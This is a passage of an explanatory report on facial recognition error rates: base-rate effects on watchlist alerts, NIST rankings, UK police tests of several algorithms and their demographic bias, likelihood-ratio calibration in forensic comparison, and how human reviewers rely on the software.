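The share of matches that are right depends on how many of the people searched are in the gallery, as well as on the threshold. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 passers-by against a watchlist that includes 10 of them, and the system detects 90% of listed people with an FPIR of 0.1%. It raises 9 true alerts, and the other 99,990 people produce about 100 false ones (99,990 × 0.001).

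| | FPIR of 0.1% | FPIR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | 9 |
| Listed people missed | 1 | 1 |
| False alerts | 100 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 8% | 47% |

Even with an FPIR of 0.01%, slightly more than half the alerts are wrong. The second column also assumes that detection stays at 90%, but the higher threshold would probably miss more of the listed people.

In general, if a fraction p of passers-by are on the list,

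share of alerts that are correct = p(1 − FNIR) / [p(1 − FNIR) + (1 − p) × FPIR]

If 100 of the 100,000 people were on the list instead of 10, an FPIR of 0.1% would give 90 true alerts and 100 false ones, so 47% would be correct. If nobody on the list walked past, every alert would be false, even though the system's error rates are the same in all these cases.

Overall accuracy hides this problem, as it can with pairs of photographs. The system with an FPIR of 0.1% classifies 99.9% of passers-by correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% correctly.

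NIST contrasts watchlists, where nearly everyone scanned is absent from the gallery, with aircraft boarding, where nearly everyone is in it. If only 100 of every 100,000 people at boarding gates were not in the gallery, an FPIR of 0.1% would produce an average of one false positive per million passengers. An FPIR that suits an airline can therefore produce too many false alerts for a watchlist operator. NIST gives the example of Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain. The Federal Trade Commission found that Rite Aid's system had produced thousands of false positives, and in 2023 it banned the company from using facial surveillance for five years.

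A longer watchlist requires a lower FMR to keep the same FPIR. By the formula, an FPIR of 0.1% requires an FMR of one in a million for a list of 1,000 images and one in 10 million for a list of 10,000. If the operator adds images without raising the threshold, false alerts rise roughly in proportion to the size of the list. The operator also needs to know whether the FPIR applies to a person or to a single video frame, since each frame searched is another chance of a false alert.

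### NIST's search results

NIST ranks search algorithms by their FNIR at an FPIR of 0.3%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. In the watchlist example, this FPIR would mean about 300 false alerts. The table gives results that companies and the trade press have reported from several rounds of NIST's test. The FPIR for IDEMIA's 2023 result and NEC's 2025 result is assumed to be the usual 0.3%.

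| Algorithm's developer and date | Images | Gallery | FNIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEMIA, an earlier round | Mugshots | 1.6 million | 0.16% | 0.3% |
| IDEMIA, the same round | Visa and border photographs | 1.6 million | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| IDEMIA, February 2023 | Mugshots | 12 million | 0.12% | 0.3% |
| Neurotechnology, March 2023 | Mugshots | 12 million | 0.65% | 0.3% |
| NEC, April 2025 | Mugshots | 12 million | 0.07% | 0.3% |
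| IDEMIA, August 2026 | Mugshots | 12 million | Not stated | Not stated |

The first two rows come from ID Tech Wire, and the other figures come from Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* and Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.

NEC's algorithm missed about 7 in 10,000 people who were in a gallery of 12 million, at a threshold where about 30 in 10,000 searches for people not in the gallery returned a match. If each search made 12 million independent comparisons, that false positive identification rate would correspond to a false match rate of about 1 in 4 billion. This is a very good result, but it is for mugshots and doesn't apply to frames from a street camera.

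Even in NIST's tests, some searches are much harder. Grother shows results for a Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024 on a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs. When the gallery photograph showed a person in their early teens and the probe was taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men.

Reports of these results are easy to misread. Biometric Update wrote in 2023 that IDEMIA had "correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces". But 12 million is the size of the gallery, and 99.88% of the searches for people in it succeeded. ID Tech Wire turned IDEMIA's FNIR of 0.35% into "an accuracy rate of 99.65 percent", which doesn't include false positives.

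### What a claim to first place leaves out

In the August 2026 announcement mentioned earlier, IDEMIA Public Security claimed first place in "most of the tested scenarios" of NIST's search test. The announcement gives the size of the largest mugshot gallery, 12 million people, but no FNIR, FPIR or threshold. It also omits the algorithm's name, the scenarios in which IDEMIA was not first, and its lead over the next company.

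If NEC's 2025 algorithm was still in the ranking, IDEMIA's FNIR on the 12 million mugshots should be 0.07% or lower. A perfect algorithm would find only 7 more people in 10,000 searches than one with an FNIR of 0.07%, so any lead at that level is small in absolute terms.

IDEMIA also says it cut identification errors in visa-border searches by more than 40% compared with its 2025 submission. A 40% cut could take the FNIR from 5% to 3% or from 0.05% to 0.03%. A 40% cut from the 0.35% IDEMIA scored in the earlier round would mean 14 fewer misses in 10,000 searches.

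NIST's ranking has several categories, and companies can choose which to advertise. In February 2024, NEC led half of them, and the Chinese companies CloudWalk and SenseTime led two each. ROC (2025), a US company, announced that it was the "#1 Western vendor" for investigative search, in a test that matched photographs from immigration lanes and traveller kiosks against 1.6 million people. The claim excludes non-Western companies, which may have done better. Investigative searches also have no threshold, so first place in them is not evidence of a low false positive rate for people who are not in the gallery.

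### Why larger galleries contain more look-alikes

A larger gallery is more likely to contain someone who closely resembles the person in the probe. NIST ran 331,254 searches on galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million for people who were not in them. Scores tended to be higher with the larger gallery, which NIST attributes to this effect. By the formula, the FMR must be 7.5 times lower to keep the FPIR the same when the gallery grows from 1.6 million to 12 million.

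The number of searches also limits how precisely the test can measure a low FPIR. An FPIR of 0.3% means about 990 false positives in 331,254 searches, which is enough for a precise estimate. An FPIR of 0.01%, as in the better watchlist example, would mean only about 33.

Some look-alikes are relatives. Grother estimates that 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins. About 58% of fraternal pairs are the same sex, so roughly another 1.4% of people have a same-sex fraternal twin. Since 1980, the rate of identical twins has risen by half and the rate of fraternal twins has nearly doubled.

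In a separate study, NIST (2022) tested whether one-to-one algorithms could tell identical and fraternal twins apart, using immigration-related images and photographs from Twins Days, an annual gathering of twins in Ohio. NIST now runs a continuing test for the same problem. According to its demographics slides, a search for somebody who is not in the gallery can still return that person's identical twin, even with a high threshold.

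If an algorithm could never tell identical twins apart, its lowest possible FPIR would depend on how much of the population was in the gallery. If the gallery holds a random 5% of the US population, someone who is not in it has a 0.7% × 5% chance, or about 1 in 2,900, of having an identical twin who is. If it holds 90% of the population, as a national identity database might, the chance is about 1 in 160. Twins alone would then give an FPIR of 0.63%, twice the rate NIST uses for its ranking. Raising the threshold would not help until it was high enough to exclude twins, and by then it would probably reject many true matches too.

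In a police database the chance may be higher than this calculation suggests, because siblings who grow up together may be more likely than two random people to both have a record. The number of twin pairs also grows faster than the gallery. If the gallery covers twice the share of the population, it holds twice as many people and each is twice as likely to have their twin in it, so the number of pairs rises fourfold.

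Grother lists twins and siblings among the few cases where people may do better than software, if the images are good enough. A reviewer may find a mole or scar that appears in only one of the photographs. Before treating a high score as a match, an investigator should also find out whether the candidate has a twin or a sibling of similar age.

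## What tests of police systems have found

A police force's error rates depend on the product and threshold it uses. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, has tested several systems that police use or plan to use. The four tests below used photographs or video of the same 401 volunteers, so their results are easier to compare than most.

### The algorithm that searches the Police National Database

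UK police can search for an unknown suspect among about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody. This is called retrospective facial recognition, because the search uses an image recorded earlier, which may come from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) that the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, published in December alongside NPL's test of the software. The software is Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5.

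*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), used a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers of Asian, black and white women and men. NPL recruited volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and added a custody-style photograph of each to the gallery. It then ran 3,513 searches with other pictures of the volunteers, including selfies and phone photographs. To measure false positives, it ran 3,914 searches with the searched person's photograph removed from the gallery.

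With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. The table gives the results with a threshold. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is calculated from the 3,914 searches in which the right person was not in the gallery.

| Threshold | Right person returned | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white women | FPIR, black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
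| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. Nearly all the false positives for black people came from searches for black women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for black men. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

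At a threshold of 0.80, the system produces almost 100 times as many false positives for black women as for white women. News reports often quote this ratio, but it is very imprecise. The standard error of the rate for white people is as large as the rate itself, as happens when all the false positives come from one person. The difference between the groups is far too large to be chance, but one more white volunteer with a false positive could have roughly halved the ratio. The ratio is 12 at a threshold of 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70, although the system matches many more photographs of black women to strangers at those lower thresholds.

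A false positive in one of these searches affects somebody in the database, who may become a suspect. NPL estimated who would top the candidate list if the people searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales, and none of them were in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be about 7% of the people searched for but 27% of the top candidates. Black women would be 1% and 9%, and white men 69% and 29%. These figures assume NPL's evenly balanced gallery. The real database probably holds a larger share of white people, which would put more of them on the lists.

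NPL's error rates don't apply directly to real searches. Its test photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas many police images are much worse. The national database is also about 105 times as large as the test gallery. An FPIR of 2.7% in the test would rise to 94% for a gallery that size, according to the formula from the previous section. That estimate is probably too high, because false positives in the test were concentrated among certain people, but the real rate at the same threshold should be well above 2.7%.

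The Home Office says that at the police's operational setting, the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the gallery, but it doesn't say what the setting is. In NPL's table, the figure reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, so police were probably using a threshold no higher than that.

### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the Home Office published the test. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey describe internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces. The chiefs learned of NPL's findings in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias. The order lasted about a month, until forces complained that searches were producing too few leads.

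Raising the threshold cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 more would produce no potential match. According to the documents, the change greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

These percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct, because a potential match may be the wrong person. With NPL's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only about 7% of the correct answers. Police searches lost three quarters of their potential matches, probably both because many of these were wrong and because bad images gave some correct ones low scores. Forces could find out by recording how many candidates at each setting later turned out to be the right person.

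Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raises the question of whether facial recognition becomes useful only if users accept racial and gender bias. The trade-off is smaller with good photographs. At a threshold of 0.85, the software still found 97.4% of the people in the gallery, and the FPIR for black women was 1.2% instead of 9.9%. With poor images, the software would miss more people at that threshold.

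A high threshold can also make the software miss people in some groups more often than in others. At a threshold of 0.90, nobody in NPL's test had a false positive, but the software found 99.0% of Asian men and 83.0% of black men. Police who want equal treatment therefore have to decide which error to equalise. For people in the database, false positives matter more, because a missed match doesn't make anyone a suspect.

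The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use, so outsiders can't tell which row of NPL's table is closest to a real search. The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and then an investigating officer check every potential match, but NPL didn't test how well they catch mistakes.

Part of the problem is that police last upgraded the software in 2021. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that newer Cognitec algorithms have a lower false match rate for the group with the most errors in NIST's tests. A newer version might let police reduce the bias without losing so many leads.

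### IDEMIA's replacement

The Home Office has instead chosen an algorithm from IDEMIA for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs as the Cognitec test. The right person came first in all 3,513 searches, with a score of at least 3,981. When the right person was not in the gallery, no candidate scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those two scores therefore gave no errors for any group.

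Outside that range, some differences between groups reappear. The next table compares the two algorithms, whose scores are on different scales.

| Algorithm and threshold | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| IDEMIA, 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| IDEMIA, 2,010 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 9.1% |
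| IDEMIA, 3,052 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

IDEMIA's algorithm is clearly better than Cognitec's. At a similar overall FPIR, its gap between white and black people is much smaller, and the differences between ethnic groups in the table are small enough to be due to chance. But at a very high threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found 95.3% of black men and 90.2% of black women, a statistically significant difference.

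The test can't guarantee error-free searches in practice. Even if all 3,914 searches without a correct answer were independent, zero false positives would show only that the FPIR was below about 0.08% for a gallery of 180,000. With a gallery of 19 million and poorer images, the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 may disappear, and police would again have to choose between false positives and missed matches.

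The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the IDEMIA test claims only that some settings give high accuracy with no significant difference between groups. It says that the settings will be chosen using NPL's test and other evidence, and that police can change them later. By November 2026 the Home Office's wording was stronger. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes a new retrospective algorithm, presumably IDEMIA's, as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

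That announcement also shows that the replacement is not yet in general use. Police forces will be able to roll it out "from next year" (2027), although the Home Office had earlier expected it to be operational in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that a police inspection found the current algorithm is still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

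### NEC NeoFace on stored images and live video

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) test NEC's NeoFace V4 software in 2022. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reports that in retrospective searches the right person always came first among about 178,400 gallery photographs. NPL called this result equitable because the success rate was 100% for every group. But the searches used no score threshold, so they couldn't show whether some groups would have more false positives than others. No single threshold would have separated all the correct matches from the wrong ones, because 13 correct matches scored below the highest-scoring wrong one.

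NPL also tested NeoFace for live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist in real time. The volunteers walked among the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Staff scanned the volunteers' badges on each walk, so NPL knew whom the system should have recognised. NPL later replayed the video through the system with a watchlist of about 178,000 photographs.

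| Threshold | Listed people found | FPIR | Asian people with a false alert | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

The FPIR here is calculated over about 4,000 walks past the cameras by people who were not on the watchlist. To estimate the rate for a watchlist of 10,000, which is closer in size to those the Metropolitan Police used, Mansfield divides it by 17.8. With slightly looser face detection settings, this gives about one false alert in 6,000 walks. Those settings also raised the share of listed people found to 89% at a threshold of 0.60.

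The Metropolitan Police said the study had found no statistically significant bias, but others dispute that reading, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. The police statement matches NPL's result at thresholds of 0.60 and above, but at 0.56 and 0.58 black people had significantly more false alerts than the other groups.

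Even at 0.60, the test is weak evidence that the groups are equal. None of the six people with a false alert was white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks. If every walk carried the same risk, this would happen about 3% of the time. Such a comparison is easy to pick out after seeing the results, so it only hints at a difference. However, six people are too few to rule one out.

Mansfield recommends a threshold of 0.60 or higher where possible. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, says some police live systems use 0.60. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* gives NPL's recommendation as 0.64 and says the Home Office has adopted it. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 removed the remaining false alerts but increased the share of listed people who were missed from 15% to 21%.

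The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has since tested another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, on the same video. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives an FPIR of about 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000 at a threshold of 55, with 89% of listed people found. NPL judged the system equitable at that threshold, where only three volunteers had a false alert even with a watchlist of 180,000. It judged the system not equitable at a threshold of 50 with a watchlist of 18,000, where the differences between groups were statistically significant and the worst group's FPIR was above 1 in 1,000.

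That limit comes from College of Policing guidance, which suggests an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. The limit is loose for a busy street. In the previous section's watchlist example, only 8% of alerts were correct at an FPIR of 1 in 1,000.

Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition cameras after identifying "potential accuracy and bias risks", according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO gives no error rates, so the pause doesn't show how serious the problem was.

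### What police divide false alerts by

Police in England and Wales scanned 13.3 million faces in 613 live deployments between 2015 and late September 2025, according to *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025). Police often report false alerts from such deployments as a share of all faces scanned. This share is close to the FPIR because almost nobody who passes a camera is on the watchlist.

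The table gives three examples. The British Transport Police figures come from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The Australian figures come from *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by the software supplier CaraComp, which draws on Yahoo News Australia. The figures for Holyhead, a Welsh ferry port, are totals for the November sessions in a government table, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*.

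| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts ÷ faces | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Transport Police, London | Over 500,000 | 1 | Under 0.0002% | No arrests directly from the system |
| Western Australia Police | 905,117 | 8 | 0.0009% | 79 arrests |
| Holyhead | 7,512 | 0 | 0% | 2 correct alerts, 1 arrest |

Dividing the number of false alerts by the number of faces estimates the risk that one pass by a camera will cause a false alert. An officer who receives an alert needs to know the probability that it is wrong, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of all alerts.

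The two rates can be very different. If the false match in the London rail trial was the system's only alert, 100% of its alerts were wrong, although its error rate per face was under 0.0002%. At Holyhead, both alerts were correct. By the 3/n rule from earlier, no false alerts among 7,512 faces suggests a rate below about 1 in 2,500 per face. But two correct alerts are weak evidence that the next one will be correct, because a system with half its alerts wrong would still get two out of two right a quarter of the time.

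Western Australia Police ran their trial for three months at 36 locations and described the eight false alerts as a 0.0009% error rate. CaraComp doesn't give the total number of alerts, but the reported outcomes allow a rough estimate. Besides the 79 arrests, police approached 114 registered sex offenders and made eight welfare checks. If there were 201 correct alerts, one for each of these outcomes, about 4% of all alerts were false. That would be more than 4,000 times the published rate but still a good result, with about 25 correct alerts for every false one.

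The 905,117 faces may also include the same person more than once, since a commuter who passes a camera every day probably counts each time. The risk of a false alert also varies from person to person. In the NeoFace test, one volunteer caused both false alerts at a threshold of 0.62. Such a person could face repeated stops even if the average rate of false alerts was very low.

McConvey (2026) reports in *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* that NEC supplies the Western Australian system, so NPL's tests offer a rough comparison. The trial produced about one false alert per 113,000 faces. For NEC's 2022 software, Mansfield estimates one per 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 and a threshold of 0.60. A newer algorithm, a higher threshold or a shorter watchlist could explain the difference. The settings matter greatly at national scale. Over 13.3 million faces,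 the Western Australian rate would produce about 120 false alerts, while NPL's estimate for a watchlist of 10,000 would produce about 2,200.

Arrest counts don't measure either error rate. The Home Office says fixed cameras that the Metropolitan Police tested in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Its announcement doesn't give the number of faces scanned, alerts or false alerts, so readers can't work out how often the system was wrong.

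None of these trials shows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert, because police don't know the identity of everyone who passed the cameras. NPL could measure this only because it knew when each volunteer walked past. A force can keep false alerts close to zero by setting a very high threshold, and its published figures won't show how many wanted people the system missed.

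Small numbers also make it hard to compare groups. Western Australia Police linked their eight false alerts to darker skin, poor lighting and low-quality watchlist photographs, but CaraComp notes that they published no breakdown by group. A breakdown would need the number of false alerts and the number of faces scanned in each group, and eight false alerts would be too few for a reliable comparison.

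## Judging how strong a match is as evidence

A court usually has to weigh a single match. Suppose the software gives a CCTV image and a suspect's photograph a similarity score of 0.52. The score isn't a probability, and the chance that the images show the same person can't be calculated from it alone. That chance also depends on how often strangers get a score like this with similar images, and on how likely the suspect was to be the person on camera before anyone compared the faces.

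### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio (LR) measures how strongly a score supports one explanation over the other:

LR = P(score | same person) / P(score | different people)

The likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of getting this score if the two images show the same person, divided by the probability of getting it if they show different people. An LR above 1 supports "same person", an LR below 1 supports "different people", and an LR of 1 supports neither. *Embedding Aggregation for Forensic Facial Comparison* (2023) describes the LR as the recommended way for forensic scientists to report such comparisons. The second probability depends on which other people are used for comparison. *Improving the evidential value of low quality face images with aggregation* takes them from a single population and allows for facts about the case, such as where the image was captured.

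Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 mated pairs and a million non-mated pairs of images like those in the case. Of these, 400 mated pairs (4%) and 40 non-mated pairs (0.004%) score between 0.50 and 0.54. A score of 0.52 then has an LR of 4 ÷ 0.004, or 1,000.

To work out the odds that the suspect is the person on camera, the court has to combine the LR with everything else it knows:

odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × LR

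If a million other people could have been on camera and the score is the only evidence against the suspect, the odds that the suspect is the person on camera are one to a million before the comparison. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises those odds to one to a thousand, so the suspect is still almost certainly the wrong person. About 40 of the million others would score in the same narrow band as the suspect.

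If other evidence had already narrowed the possibilities to the suspect and ten equally likely people, the prior odds would be 1 to 10, and the same LR would raise them to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. Lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy to treat an LR of 1,000 as odds of 1,000 to 1 without multiplying it by the prior odds. An expert on faces can supply the LR but not the prior odds, which depend on the rest of the case.

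### Converting scores to likelihood ratios

Counting pairs in narrow bands takes a lot of data, so laboratories usually fit a curve to the scores instead. This is called calibration. A common method, logistic regression, assumes that

ln LR = a + b × score

and finds the values of a and b that best fit a set of mated and non-mated pairs. If a is −6 and b is 25, a score of 0.24 has an LR of 1, a score of 0.40 has an LR of 55 and a score of 0.52 has an LR of about 1,100. A higher score always gives a higher LR, as *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) recommends.

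On the same curve, a score of 0.80 would have an LR of 1.2 million, but a million non-mated pairs are too few to support that figure reliably. Careful laboratories therefore cap the LR at a level their data can justify.

A calibration is reliable only to the extent that its images resemble those in the case. With blurrier images, a score of 0.52 might occur in 2% of mated pairs and 0.02% of non-mated ones, which gives an LR of 100 instead of 1,000. Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and Worring (2022) compared three ways of calibrating face scores in *Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation*. They found that using a quality score or features of the images worked better than a naive calibration.

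The strength of a match as evidence also depends on how typical the face is. Two photographs can be very similar because they show the same person or because they show two people with a common type of face. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* argues that a score should reflect typicality as well as similarity, but an ordinary cosine score measures only similarity.

### One calibration for every group

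False match rates differ between demographic groups, so a single calibration for all groups may overstate the evidence against some suspects and understate it against others. Geradts (2026) measured this effect in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*.

Few collections of surveillance footage include many people from each demographic group, so Geradts generated 4,991 synthetic people, balanced across 18 ancestry groups, gender and age. An image generator made a passport photograph of each person, and an editing model then placed each person in 13 everyday scenes. Geradts degraded these images to resemble CCTV stills, with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide, and also simulated video from six types of camera. The test included 689,484 comparisons, and those between different people always used two people of the same ancestry and gender.

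Geradts tested an unnamed commercial recogniser that forensic laboratories use and seven open models: two versions of ArcFace, four of AdaFace and a 100-layer network trained on Glint360K. The table gives the commercial system's results at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000. The third column is the likelihood ratio (LR) of a bare "match", calculated as (1 − FNMR) ÷ FMR, where FNMR is the false non-match rate. The last column shows the gap that a single calibration produced between the LRs of the most overstated and most understated groups.

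| Images | FNMR | LR of a match | Gap between extreme groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited scenes | 13.2% | 870 | 2.6 times |
| CCTV stills | 17.1% | 830 | 7.4 times |
| Video | 44.0% | 560 | 4.5 times |

The LR in the third column is an average over all scores above the threshold, so a pair that only just passes should be given a lower LR. Because the false non-match rate (FNMR) on video is high, a failure to match does little to clear a suspect. Its LR is about 0.44, which roughly halves the odds that the suspect is the person in the video.

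On passport photographs, false match rates hardly differed between groups. On CCTV stills and video, the rate was two to three times the average for people of South Asian, Southeast Asian or Afro-Caribbean ancestry, while European faces had almost no false matches. To measure the effect on likelihood ratios (LRs), Geradts calibrated each system once on everyone and once for each group separately. Averaged over seven systems, the single calibration roughly doubled the LR for Indonesian faces and cut it to about 40% for Northern European ones, relative to the average group. If the correct LR for both were 100, the Indonesian suspect would get about 210 and the Northern European about 39, more than a fivefold difference.

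The usual summary of LR quality hides this error. It is called Cllr, and its formula is

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over mated pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over non-mated pairs]

A perfect system has a Cllr of 0, and one that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1. Calibrating each group separately removed the gap between groups by design but did not improve the overall Cllr. Geradts therefore recommends reporting results for each group and type of image.

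Newer recognisers were more accurate but not fairer. The newest model in the test, an AdaFace transformer with KP-RPE, had the best Cllr on edited scenes and CCTV stills, but on video it had the largest gap between groups, about 6.5 times. When Geradts added image quality to the calibration, AdaFace's Cllr on video improved from 0.44 to 0.26 but the gap stayed the same, so poor image quality didn't explain it.

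### Checks on real faces

Synthetic faces can introduce bias. Geradts had to remove 70% of the West African people created by one generator because they were near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern Europeans. Groups with more uniform faces tended to have higher FMRs, so part of the measured gap probably came from the generator. With a second generator, the gap in LRs was about half as large on a logarithmic scale.

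Geradts then repeated the calibration test on two collections of real celebrity photographs, BFW and RFW, using six open recognisers. The table shows the factor by which a single calibration changed each group's likelihood ratio, relative to the average group.

| Group | BFW | RFW |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Asian | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Black or African | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| White or Caucasian | 0.3 | 0.8 |

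In both collections, a single calibration favours white suspects over Indian ones. Geradts also says that both show overstated LRs for black faces, but the BFW figures show no such shift. The size of the effect is even less certain. The gap between the extreme groups was a factor of 6 to 15 on BFW, depending on the recogniser, but only about 2 on RFW, which has better images. The fivefold figure therefore shows what can happen, but it shouldn't be used as a correction factor in a real case.

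The study has other limits. Geradts simulated the blur and compression, the synthetic people barely aged or changed expression, and the BFW and RFW tests didn't include the commercial system. One ArcFace version was also used to build the image set, which inflates that version's results.

Calibrating each group separately has the same drawback as setting separate thresholds, because somebody must first establish the suspect's group. Geradts tried T-norm, which compares each face with 600 others and uses the mean and standard deviation of those scores to rescale the original score. A version that used only the 100 most similar faces cut the average gap on synthetic video from 5.6 times to 2.3 times. But on real surveillance images from SCface, that version gave 4% to 7% of non-mated pairs a misleading LR, meaning one above 1. Plain T-norm did so for about 0.5%. However, SCface has only 130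 people, most of them Croatian.

Undetected faces can distort this kind of validation too. At its default minimum face size, the commercial system failed to detect a face in 22% of the images, mostly CCTV and video images with small faces. Changing the setting cut this to 3.3%. Geradts points out that experts often have to compare these difficult images by eye.

### How well people compare faces

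Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested people and software on the same 20 difficult pairs of faces. The people included forensic examiners, who make slow, detailed comparisons that can support testimony in court; facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons to help produce leads; super-recognisers, who have a natural talent for faces and need no training; and students. Everyone except the students had three months to finish.

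The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random mated pair gets a higher rating than a random non-mated one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Group | People | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The four algorithms' AUCs ranged from 0.68, for one published in 2015, to 0.96, for the best from 2017. The test used 12 mated and 8 non-mated pairs, so each AUC is based on only 96 comparisons of a mated pair with a non-mated pair, and the best algorithm's lead over the median examiner amounts to about three of these comparisons. The differences between examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers were not statistically significant.

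Individuals varied far more than the medians suggest. Each of the three specialist groups had at least one member who did worse than the median student. A court should therefore ask for an examiner's own test results as well as their job title. Examiners rarely made confident mistakes, though, and gave the strongest "same person" rating to only 0.9% of pairs showing different people.

Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores produced a median AUC of 1.0, better than averaging two examiners' ratings. Phillips and colleagues suggest that people and software have different weaknesses, which partly cancel out. The examiners in this test never saw the algorithm's answers, whereas reviewers in practice often know that the software has reported a match.

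Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole rating scale and agreed with one another more than super-recognisers did, while super-recognisers tended to give highly confident answers. This makes examiners better suited to telling a court how strong the evidence is.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

Knowing the software's answer changes people's judgments. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed volunteers pairs of faces labelled "same person" or "different people". When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of the pairs labelled "same" and 17% of those labelled "different". They could tell faces apart equally well in both cases, but the "same" label made them more willing to call a pair a match. The effect was the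 same whether they thought the label came from a computer or a person.

Reviewers can also make a good system less accurate. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* by Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), 129 people judged pairs of faces, then saw a simulated system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have reached 92.3% by accepting every answer. On 138 of the 774 trials where the system was wrong, people abandoned a correct answer to follow it. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* by Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) describes the same two faults in earlier work, where people overturned the system's correct decisions and failed to correct its wrong ones.

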